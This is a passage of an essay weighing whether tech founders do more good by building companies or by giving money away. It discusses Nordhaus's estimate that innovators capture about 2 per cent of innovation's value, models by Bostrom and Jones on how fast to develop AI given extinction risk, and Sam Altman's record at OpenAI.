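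Nordhaus estimated $\alpha$ from US data on non-farm business from 1948 to 2001. He measured how much higher profit margins were when productivity grew faster, then used the formula to calculate the $\alpha$ that would produce that difference. He did this in eight ways, including with yearly and ten-year figures, and got values of roughly 5 to 10 per cent.

He could not estimate $\lambda$ from the same data, so he assumed 20 per cent a year, which fits evidence on how long companies keep paying to renew patents. Other researchers' estimates ran from 10 to 25 per cent. His eight values for $\alpha$ lie between 1.5 and 5.2 per cent if $\lambda$ is 10 per cent, and between 13.7 and 20.9 per cent if it is 40 per cent. But the profit margin barely changes, because a higher starting share offsets the faster decay. He dropped a version that followed profits from year to year because it gave nonsensical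 results, including negative decay rates.

He combined a starting share ($\alpha$) of 7 per cent and a decay rate ($\lambda$) of 20 per cent with economic growth of 3 per cent a year and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the rate at which future money loses value compared with money today. From these he estimated that innovators capture 2.2 per cent of the total present value of innovation, and his other estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary by NBER, which issued the paper, also attributes the 2.2 per cent to that starting share and decay rate.

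Nordhaus lists these inputs without printing the formula. The simplest one that uses them is

$$0.07 \times \frac{0.10 - 0.03}{0.10 + 0.20 - 0.03} \approx 0.018$$

This gives 1.8 per cent, a little under his figure and well inside his range. The numerator reflects that buyers' savings last forever and grow with the economy, and the extra 0.20 in the denominator reflects that the innovator's share also fades. A discount rate of 5 per cent would lower the result to about 0.6 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on how much we care about buyers in the distant future, and someone who cares about them a lot should think Andreessen's ratio is too low.

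Andreessen rounded 2.2 per cent to 2. The unrounded figure gives a ratio of 44:1, and Nordhaus's range gives ratios from 29:1 to 76:1. The rounding is harmless, but applying the ratio to particular people and their money is a problem.

### From an average to a fortune

Nordhaus drew a discouraging lesson for investors. In the late 1990s the stock market had priced internet and computer companies as if they would keep a very large share of the value they created. In his example, that assumption would have raised their worth by $5.8 trillion, while a 7 per cent share would have raised it by $410 billion. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) added estimates for major industries, reached the same overall conclusion, and blamed the bubble on the alchemist fallacy.

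His 2.2 per cent is an average, and industries differ widely. Drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of new medicines while their patents last. Farming has become far more productive without making farmers or the makers of farm equipment especially profitable. So we can't work out from a founder's fortune how much value he created. A fortune of $100 billion could be 2 per cent of $5 trillion or 20 per cent of $500 billion.

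The ratio also doesn't apply to most of the money that companies make. Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return, which he estimated were 3.8 per cent of corporate profits over the period. An investor who puts $1 million into a startup and earns the usual return for that risk has made no Schumpeterian profit. Nordhaus's figures therefore don't support the claim, as Axios paraphrased Andreessen, that every dollar an innovator makes for himself equals a $50 donation to society. The figures also don't cover profits from monopoly power, which Nordhaus treats as a separate source and which probably contributed a good deal to some tech fortunes.

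Companies created only part of the other 98 per cent. Nordhaus measured all productivity growth, including growth from improvements that nobody owns, such as better weather forecasts, and from ideas that came from abroad. Mother Jones points out that the internet, GPS and email began with government investment. If public research produced a fifth of the gains, founders can't count that fifth as their gift.

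The calculation also leaves out harm. Nordhaus measured social gains by the fall in production costs, so a machine that makes cigarettes more cheaply adds to them. He didn't need to count harm to smokers or anyone else to study how innovators and buyers divide the savings, but an argument that innovation is philanthropic has to count it. With AI the omitted harm might be very large, although Andreessen would say that slowing AI causes deaths too.

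### The next dollar

Even if Andreessen is right that companies pass on 98 per cent of the value they create, a founder learns very little from this about what to do with his money, because the ratio of value passed on to value kept does not measure how much value there is. The ratio is the same for a gadget worth $1 to its buyers, whose maker keeps 2 cents, as for a malaria cure whose maker keeps 2 per cent. A donor who pays for malaria nets keeps nothing, so his ratio is infinite, however little good the nets do.

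Effective altruists ask what difference the next dollar makes, and the same question applies to investments. If a popular AI startup wants to raise $10 million and has $50 million in offers, a founder who invests $1 million mostly displaces another investor, and the startup will do roughly what it would have done anyway. If he backs a good company that everyone else has turned down, he may be responsible for everything it goes on to do. He can't work out which situation he is in from an average over fifty years of American business.

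The buyers of a founder's product keep their savings whether he gives his profits away, invests them or spends them on himself. The 50:1 argument may therefore be a good reason to have built the company. But Verdon recommends investing the profits rather than giving them away, and that requires some evidence that the next investment will do more good than the gift.

If innovators keep only 2 per cent of the value they create, that is also an argument for gifts, because profit-seeking investors will turn down many projects that would be worth far more to the world than they cost. A vaccine for a disease of poor countries could save millions of lives and still lose money. Donors can pay for this kind of research, and Nordhaus's figure suggests there may be many such projects.

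### Barro and the value of Microsoft

Others argued this way before the accelerationists. The Harvard economist Robert Barro compared a company with a gift more directly in *Bill Gates's Charitable Vistas* (2007), published in the Wall Street Journal sixteen years before the manifesto. He was annoyed by a speech in which Bill Gates had talked about philanthropy and not about software.

In the text the Hoover Institution published, Barro estimates that Microsoft's software benefits society by at least as much as customers pay for it, which was $44 billion in 2006. He multiplies this by 22, the ratio of Microsoft's market value to its yearly earnings, and gets $970 billion, more than ten times the roughly $90 billion Gates planned to give away. Barro concludes that Gates was "kidding himself" if he thought his foundation could match the company.

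Critics asked what other companies would have done if Microsoft had never existed. *What's the social value of Microsoft?* (2007), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, replies that a fair comparison would also have to include those companies' revenues and monopolies, which nobody can know. The post assumes these unknowns cancel out and argues that Barro's estimate of Microsoft's social value was too low, because Microsoft could not charge each customer the most they would pay and many people copied its software for free.

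The reply is convincing about the size of the benefit but not about Gates's part in it. Someone else would probably have sold an operating system, and calling the comparison even ignores the question of how much Gates added. Barro's $970 billion is also the value of Microsoft's future operations, which were going to continue whatever Gates did with his fortune, so he could give away $90 billion without the world losing that value.

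Barro thought his argument did not cover all fortunes. He saw a much better case for Warren Buffett to "give back", because Buffett had made his money picking stocks and the social benefit of that is hard to identify. This exception is a problem for investors who cite the 50:1 ratio. Andreessen's position is better than Buffett's, since venture capitalists fund new companies while a stock picker mostly buys shares from other shareholders. But a venture capitalist's social value depends on funding companies that others would not have funded, or on advising companies better than other investors would.

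### Replies from the defenders

Defenders of the accelerationist view can fairly say that their case doesn't depend on a 50:1 ratio. If innovators kept 20 per cent of the value, others would still get four dollars for every one the innovators made. A critic who says the real ratio is much lower has not shown that building companies does little good.

Accelerationists also argue that business corrects its mistakes faster. John Arnold, a billionaire and major philanthropist, told Semafor that some of today's scepticism about philanthropy is merited because its "feedback loop" is so much longer than in business, if it exists at all. That is often true. A company whose product nobody wants runs out of money, while a useless charity can go on for decades if its donors like it. But effective altruists founded GiveWell and similar groups for this reason, and donors who use them get much better information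 than this criticism implies.

Verdon's point that companies sustain themselves seems weaker. Investors look for companies that will pay them back, so the companies that best fit Verdon's description need a founder's money least. Charities that distribute nets depend on gifts because the people who need the nets cannot pay.

Barro's largest example is China, where the number of people below a standard poverty line fell by about 250 million between 1970 and 2000. No charity has done anything comparable. But Barro attributes the decline to better government and above all to the embrace of markets, so the example is better evidence about economic policy than about whether a rich American should buy shares in a startup.

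How well the argument applies to AI depends on what share of the value AI companies will keep, and Nordhaus's data end in 2001. His reasons for expecting internet companies to keep little of the value partly apply to AI, since information costs a lot to produce and very little to copy. But few companies can afford the data centres that the largest models need, so copying is harder than it was for an online toy shop. If AI companies started by keeping 50 per cent of the gains and everything else in Nordhaus's calculation stayed the same, the simple formula above would give them about 13 per cent in the long run. Users would still get nearly seven times as much as the companies, before counting any harm.

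### Page, Bezos and Musk

Founders were making this argument well before e/acc. *The Philanthropic and Societal Value of Corporations* (Salmon, 2007) noted that Google had structured its philanthropic arm, Google.org, so that it could make for-profit investments as well as grants. Google co-founder Larry Page went further at the 2014 TED conference, when interviewer Charlie Rose reminded him that he had once considered giving his money to Elon Musk.

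Page did not retract his suggestion that he would rather give his billions to Elon Musk than to charity. He said Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", and Business Insider's *I Would Rather Give My Billions To Elon Musk Than Charity* quotes him as adding, "That's a company, and that's philanthropical." Afflictor's *We Need Revolutionary Change, Not Incremental Change* has a longer extract, in which Page complains that most people think companies are basically evil, but grants that they are partly right about companies that do the same incremental things they did twenty years ago. An audience member wrote on steve.blog (2014) that he had heard the idea from Page at a Google event the year before, so it was not a slip on stage. Business Insider couldn't tell whether Page meant it literally, and the remark did not commit him to giving Musk any money.

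Axios also quotes Jeff Bezos, who said in 2018 that the only way he could see to use so much money was "converting my Amazon winnings into space travel". It adds that PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel in 2016 described paying for lawsuits against the news site Gawker as one of his "greater philanthropic things". Thiel's example shows how broadly the word "philanthropic" can be applied once a donor no longer has to benefit anyone in particular.

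These statements all predate e/acc, so Barro, Page and Bezos cannot have got the idea from it. If anything, the influence ran the other way, since Verdon praised Page for his remark about Musk and called Page perhaps the tech founder closest to e/acc. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes Andreessen's manifesto as formalising a position that tech executives and posters already held. This fits the selection explanation, because these founders had reached their conclusion without e/acc's physical theory or Andreessen's ratio.

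Bezos made the argument again in a May 2026 interview transcribed by CNBC (2026). He said that if he did his job right, the value of his for-profit companies to civilisation would be "much, much larger" than the good he did by giving. He reasoned that customers choose to pay, so a company that pleases them must be creating value, and that a profitable company sustains itself and draws competitors who create more.

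Semafor described the remark as a change of tone from Bezos's earlier pledges, but it seems closer to what he said in 2018. In the same interview, he repeated that he would give away most of his wealth in his lifetime and said that he gives around $100 million a year to shelters for homeless families. He made an exception to his rule for things that markets won't provide, citing family shelters and vaccines that work without refrigeration. Malaria nets for people who cannot afford them would fall under the same exception, so Bezos's view and GiveWell's conflict less than the headline suggests.

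Bezos has not offered a calculation to support his comparison, and it is far from obvious what the result would be. The interviewer put his fortune at about $280 billion. Suppose he gave away half of it and saved one life for every $20,000, which is nearly four times GiveWell's estimate for nets, to allow for the cheap opportunities running out. That would save 7 million lives. Amazon has saved hundreds of millions of people time and money, and some would count that as the greater good.

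Musk immediately agreed with Bezos, replying "True" and "Bravo Jeff Bezos", according to Financial Express' *Musk praises Bezos* (2026). A month later, an anonymous account wrote that MacKenzie Scott, Bezos's former wife, was spending her fortune making the world a worse place, and Musk answered, "Sadly, yes," according to *Elon Musk on MacKenzie Scott giving away $26 billion of her fortune* (Lake, 2026). Scott has given more than $26 billion to thousands of organisations without conditions.

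His two remarks are different claims. Agreeing with Bezos means thinking that companies do more good than gifts, and a person can think that and still believe Scott's gifts do plenty of good. Musk was saying that her gifts do harm, and he gave no reason. In a December 2025 podcast he had offered a milder view, that it is easy to give money away to appear good but very hard to give it away in a way that does good. Effective altruists would agree, and would take it as a reason to hire people who are good at giving.

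The investor Bill Ackman has more experience of philanthropy than most people who make the case for building companies instead. In August 2026, *Bill Ackman agrees with Jeff Bezos* (Dina, 2026) reported that Ackman, after giving close to $1 billion over two decades, considered philanthropy "vastly less efficient at solving problems than capitalism". He complained that non-profits cannot offer their staff shares and face no market pressure. He still gives, and is putting charitable money into a new brain research institute that will spin out for-profit companies and give its staff shares in them, so even this model starts with a gift before anyone invests.

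## Whether to speed up AI: the arguments on each side

Whether a company does more good than a gift depends on what the company makes, and the two movements disagree most about companies that make AI. Accelerationists think faster AI would save very many lives, while many effective altruists think it could kill everyone. A founder who puts money into AI takes a side even if he never thinks about the dispute. Buying new shares in an AI developer speeds the field up a little, and lobbying for strict rules probably slows it down.

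### The cost of delay

Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto makes the bluntest case for speed. He thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and AI could achieve together, and he says AI could prevent many other causes of death, from car crashes to friendly fire. He concludes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and he calls the deaths that the missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

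About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If advanced AI would prevent 1 per cent of these deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 620,000 more deaths, roughly as many as malaria causes in a year. But this assumes that delaying AI by a year also delays the cures by a year. If the slowest step is testing drugs on patients, getting AI a year sooner would bring the cures forward by much less. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long trials and then reach people all over the world.

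Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI could end. An accelerationist can reply to the first question that the systems most likely to cure ageing or cancer are the very capable, general ones that worried people want to slow. The second question is harder for an accelerationist to answer, because the harm from delay has to be weighed against the harm AI could do.

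The word "murder" also implies more than Andreessen probably wants. If failing to prevent a death is a form of killing, then so is buying a yacht instead of malaria nets, which is close to what Singer argued in 1972. By that standard, Andreessen would have to show that his investments save more lives than the nets would.

A founder who accepts the cost-of-delay argument has good reason to fund medical AI and faster clinical trials, but much less reason to fund AI for advertising.

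### Markets and the danger of control

Andreessen also thinks markets correct mistakes better than regulators do. He relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among buyers and sellers, so no central planner can have it. On this view, many competing AI developers will find faulty systems sooner than any agency could, because customers abandon the bad ones.

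This works for mistakes that customers notice and survive. If a chatbot invents legal cases, a lawyer can switch to a different chatbot. If someone uses an AI system to design a pathogen, the victims may never have been its customers, and after an extinction nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, find accelerationists' "blind faith in markets" more worrying than their faith in technology. They want rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth, so they were unlikely to accept the accelerationist argument, but people who favor growth can also object that markets can't correct mistakes nobody survives.

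The accelerationists' worry about concentrated power is better founded. Somebody has to enforce a slowdown, and Bostrom lists many ways this could go wrong. An exemption for national security would push AI work into the military, with less public oversight. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat. An authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could move the world towards totalitarian rule. Effective altruists can't treat this risk as a side issue, since a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by their definition.

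But a company can also end up with too much power. A founder who fears concentrated control should fund several rival developers, or models that anyone can download and run, and should hesitate to give more money to the leading company. This conflicts with the incentives of venture investors, who earn the most when one of their companies dominates its market.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

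The best-known argument for caution, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), starts with an argument for speed. Stars are now burning energy that a spacefaring civilisation could use to keep people alive. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, and supposed that 10¹⁰ people could live around each. That makes 10²³ people at a time, so every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion possible lives. If minds can run on computers, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives a second. On these figures, few charities could do as much good as bringing settlement forward by one second.

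Bostrom then argues that this conclusion is wrong. What people do now might change the date by years or decades, but galaxies last for billions of years, and an existential catastrophe would mean losing them all. He says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The calculation behind this is short. Suppose the settled future lasts $L$ years and each year is worth $V$. A delay of $d$ years loses $dV$, and lowering the risk by $\Delta p$ gains $\Delta p \times L \times V$. The delay is therefore acceptable when

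$$d < \Delta p \times L$$

If $L$ is 1 billion years and $\Delta p$ is 0.01, $d$ can be as long as 10 million years. $V$ cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on the guesses about stars and people. Even a one-in-a-million reduction in risk would justify waiting 1,000 years. Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian can replace "maximise expected utility" with "minimise existential risk".

The figure depends on counting every future year equally. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about four months. The figure also depends on the delay lowering the risk. A pause that made war or tyranny more likely could be a bad idea by Bostrom's own reasoning.

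A founder who accepts this argument should fund whatever reduces the risk of catastrophe most per dollar, such as research on controlling AI or defences against engineered pandemics. He has almost no reason to fund faster AI development, because reaching the future it makes possible a year sooner adds about a billionth to that future's value.

### Whose lives count, and at what odds

*Astronomical Waste* also gives a reason someone might still want speed. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, so extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that it would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion lives, a loss he put in the same range as those from world poverty and disease. New technology might also let some living people survive for a very long time, but only if it arrives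 before they die. He thought that total utilitarians, who count all possible future people, should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed, while utilitarians with a person-affecting view would have to weigh the two.

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how fast to build it. When Andreessen talks of murder, he means the deaths of people who are alive now. Verdon cares about the very long future as much as Bostrom did, but he might consider it a success if machines replaced people, which most effective altruists might consider a catastrophe.

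Whether to speed up AI depends as much on the odds of catastrophe as on values. O'Neill and colleagues cite a survey in which about two thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, while 38 per cent put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. A 10 per cent chance of killing 8.2 billion people means an expected 820 million deaths, as many as occur from all causes in 13 years. At 0.1 per cent, the expected deaths equal about seven weeks of deaths from all causes. Someone who counts only living people could reasonably accept a long pause if the chance is 10 per cent, but hardly any pause if it is 0.1 per cent.

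### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, puts the risk and the benefits into one model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how long to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

$$\delta \times v \le g$$

Here $\delta$ is the yearly risk, $g$ is the growth rate, and $v$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so $v$ is about 6.

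If the risk is 1 per cent, the expected loss in the first year is 0.06 of a year's consumption and the gain is 0.10, so society should start. If the risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 0.12 and society should never start. The break-even risk is 1.67 per cent a year.

When to stop depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If $\gamma$ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has a ceiling. If $\gamma$ is 3, each adds a quarter as much. As people get richer, $v$ rises because life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. With a risk of 1 per cent, society should stop when $v$ reaches 10. If $\gamma$ is 1, that takes a 55-fold rise in consumption. If $\gamma$ is 2, $v$ equals $7c - 1$, where $c$ is consumption relative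 to today, so it reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 per cent higher.

The table gives the best time to run the AI for, how many times richer people become, and the total chance of extinction. The figures for a 0.5 per cent risk come from applying Jones's formula, and the others are his own.

| Yearly risk | $\gamma$ = 1 | $\gamma$ = 2 | $\gamma$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, over a million times richer, 50% | 11 years, 3 times richer, 5% | 5.7 years, 1.8 times richer, 3% |
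| 1% | 40 years, 55 times richer, 33% | 4.5 years, 1.6 times richer, 4% | 2.4 years, 1.3 times richer, 2% |
| 2% | Never start | Never start | Never start |

Jones says that his risk figures are made up, so the table isn't a sound basis for deciding what to do. It does suggest that a society that values only higher consumption should be cautious if $\gamma$ is 2 or more, which Jones finds more plausible.

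In a second model, where the AI carries a single risk of extinction at the start, society should accept much more risk if the AI also lengthens lives. If $\gamma$ is 2 and the AI brings 10 per cent growth, the limit is a 4.9 per cent risk. Even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1 per cent, because people's wellbeing is already at 6 on a scale that stops at 7. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average, the limit with 10 per cent growth rises to 29 per cent. Jones explains that longer life is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction and doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does.

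Giving more weight to the future can push the limit above 90 per cent. The apparent contradiction with *Astronomical Waste* arises because Jones's society must take the gamble now or live without the longer lives forever, while Bostrom's can wait until the gamble is safer. Jones acknowledges that delaying may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended the model to allow for pauses. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, the model favoured a pause under some settings.

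Jones also sees a problem with letting founders decide, because the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person and so take gambles that others would refuse. He makes this point in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his Stanford institute, SIEPR. Poor people might accept more risk than rich people, since an extra $1,000 means more to them, but nobody has asked them how much risk they would accept.

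Jones gives his clearest advice about money in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). Americans' usual willingness to pay for safety implies that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Jones finds that in most of his scenarios this justifies spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even ignoring the value of future generations. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) calculates that this would be more than $310 billion a year for the United States, and reports that Jones thinks the right amount is far above current spending. An accelerationist who thinks the risk is 1 per cent should therefore fund safety research too, out of self-interest.

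### Timing for people alive now

Twenty-three years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom worked out the person-affecting side in detail. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year, they could expect about 1,400 years. With a chance $x$ that it kills everyone at once, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

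$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 1,400-year figure is easy to doubt, but even if there were only a one in ten chance of such long lives and otherwise no gain, the limit would still be 77 per cent. A better objection is that people don't value years this way. As Bostrom points out, few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them. He also doesn't treat launching at once and never launching as the only options.

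In his next model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. The average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during each year of waiting. The table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows the best delay for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
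| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Most of these delays are short, and the risk can still be high when they end. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Discounting future years by 3 per cent favours longer delays, and in one case it lengthens the best delay from zero to 29 years.

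Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore favors moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing the system widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks the old, the sick and the poor gain most from speed. A healthy 45-year-old billionaire therefore has more reason to wait than most people, though Bostrom notes that some billionaires may hurry for glory or profit.

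The person-affecting view leaves out nearly everyone the 2003 paper counted, and Bostrom says he left the other view for future work. He also denies that his models support any particular policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's newer paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning favours haste more for Häggström, who is 58, than for a student, but Häggström fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

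A founder persuaded by Bostrom would fund rapid AI development along with the testing that makes a late pause useful. He would also have a good reason to fund ageing research that doesn't depend on AGI, because if people lived longer, they could wait much longer for a safe system.

### Building it because others will

EA-influenced founders such as Anthropic's, who build AI because they expect others to build it anyway, hold a position between the two camps. Bostrom's work on timing suggests that if they took the lead, they would have to use up their head start on extra precautions. He finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks any lead is now only a few months, so the pause would be short.

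The argument therefore holds only for a company that is ahead and willing to lose its lead. A founder who relies on it should commit in advance to the conditions under which his company will stop. He should also fund work on agreements between rivals, because two companies that trust each other can pause for longer than one company alone.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that both camps have too many plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope the group uses it wisely, according to Unchained. His alternative, d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration, would speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, preferably ones that need no central authority to run them. Better air filters would be an example, because they make pandemics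 less dangerous whatever the cause.

D/acc addresses the accelerationists' worry about control. The easier it is to defend against an attack, the less need there is for a powerful state to watch everyone who might attack. D/acc also gives investors companies to invest in. 80,000 Hours advertised a defensive acceleration programme alongside its interview with Buterin. The programme pays would-be founders' living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for partners and ideas, in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in their company.

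The weakness of d/acc is that nobody knows whether defence can keep up. A tool that finds holes in software helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them, and an air filter can't stop an AI system that has escaped its developers' control. Buterin seems to accept this. According to a short summary by Coinlive, he proposed in a January 2025 follow-up to make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and to prepare a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale computing hardware. Such a pause would need the kind of coordinated authority that d/acc is meant to avoid.

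### The camps in late 2026

The accelerationists have not changed their position much. At the start of 2026, Andreessen's firm reissued the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto. The Trump administration shares their hostility to effective altruism, but 404 Media calls Trump a "decel" president, meaning one who slows technology down. Both sides are also spending on elections.

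The cautious side has divided. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to ban advanced AI and research on improved algorithms worldwide. MacAskill and 80,000 Hours mostly try to make the arrival of AGI go well, and Anthropic's founders are building it. One of them, Jack Clark (2026), summarised Bostrom's paper in *Import AI 445* under a heading saying that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". The heading describes Bostrom's argument and may not be Clark's own opinion.

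Buterin has turned to what people might lose by relying on AI too much. In May 2026 he and colleagues discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom to act. Andreessen's firm published the conversation.

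## Sam Altman's statements, gifts and investments

Sam Altman has at different times sounded like an effective altruist and like an effective accelerationist. He has warned politicians that AI could end humanity, and he has joked with accelerationists that nobody can go faster than he does. His giving and investing have been more consistent. The large personal sums he has discussed publicly went into companies, and his best-known gift paid for an experiment that neither movement had asked for.

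### A non-profit to beat Google

In February 2015, while he ran the startup investor Y Combinator, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He shared the longtermists' main worry before OpenAI existed, although he may have come to it without any interest in effective altruism.

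Three months later, Altman sent Musk an email that became public years afterwards in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that he thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". This is the replaceability argument again, which a founder could use whether he was ambitious or worried about AI.

OpenAI began that December as a non-profit. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, traces the choice to Google's purchase of the British AI lab DeepMind the year before and to the founders' fear of a Google monopoly. Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, reports that the founders also said they wanted AGI to "benefit humanity as a whole" and wanted to work without having to make a financial return.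 Musk, Peter Thiel and others promised $1 billion, but OpenAI said in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

Effective altruists' money arrived in 2017, when Open Philanthropy made the $30 million grant that put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. The grant was probably about a fifth of the donations the non-profit had received by 2024. Altman and his co-founders had announced their aims more than a year before the grant, which doesn't fit some later press coverage that treated OpenAI as an effective altruist creation. Open Philanthropy decided that OpenAI was worth influencing, so the grant is good evidence of what effective altruists believed about AI but little evidence of what Altman believed.

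OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A year later it set up a for-profit arm, because training large models cost far more than donors were giving. Altman became chief executive and took no shares. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, he said he had taken none because most of the non-profit's directors had to have no financial interest in the company.

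### What he said in 2023

In February 2023 Altman published an essay called "Planning for AGI and beyond" on OpenAI's website. He agreed with AI safety researchers that a slow transition from human-level AI to far more capable AI would be safer than a fast one, but he used this as a reason to reach AGI soon. If developers wait, he argued, computer chips will become cheaper and more plentiful, and a breakthrough could then lead to a sudden leap because so much hardware would be ready to run it. Researchers call this stock of hardware a compute overhang.

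The overhang argument gives a cautious person a reason to hurry, but only if he doesn't also increase the supply of chips. A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more chips. The sum was unrealistic and he never raised it, but someone mainly concerned about the overhang would hardly have tried.

Altman toured the world that spring, warning politicians of the "existential" danger of AI. He shared this concern with effective altruists but did not want to be one. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had called the movement "incredibly flawed" and prone to "very weird emergent behavior". In September OpenAI, whose board included Altman, told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists", according to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023).

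At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, Altman said he had "enough money" and did not mind having no equity in OpenAI, then worth about $27 billion. Fortune (2023) also quotes him as saying, "I still get a lot of selfish benefit from this," by which he meant such things as having an impact and leading an interesting life.

Kevin Roose reported Altman's one well-documented exchange with an e/acc account in a December 2023 New York Times column, which DT Next reprinted. According to Roose, in *The Automation Race*, Altman replied "you cannot out-accelerate me" to a post by Verdon's Beff Jezos account. Altman was joking, and unlike Andreessen he did not adopt the e/acc label. Garry Tan, who by then had Altman's old job at Y Combinator, signaled support for the movement.

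Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, but also that most people alive would gain from getting it soon, could say all of this sincerely. Bostrom's recent models roughly support that position. But a chief executive who wants governments to trust him and fast-moving engineers to work for him also has reasons to say the same things.

### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. It said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board and that it had lost confidence in his ability to lead. It gave no examples and did not mention effective altruism or the pace of development.

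Others quickly offered an explanation. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" the next day, and Lichtenberg reports that he also reposted a thread attacking "doomer people". Verdon, still anonymous, wrote that effective altruists had always planned to "infiltrate" and "subvert", and advised founders to make sure their boards were friendly to e/acc. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was more careful. *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) quotes him as saying that if this really was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had just destroyed $80 billion of value.

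Reporters looked at who the directors were. Besides Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chairman, there were four:

- Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy itself.
- Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main organisations.
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of his software company, Asana.
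- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, shared many of the movement's fears about AI.

Semafor counted Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo as having deep ties to effective altruism, while Roberts named only Toner and McCauley. Without D'Angelo, the effective altruists had two of the six board seats instead of three. D'Angelo once worked with Moskovitz, but that is a weak tie. McMillan and Seetharaman (2023), in *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI*, connected the crisis to a wider division over the movement among employees and executives at AI companies.

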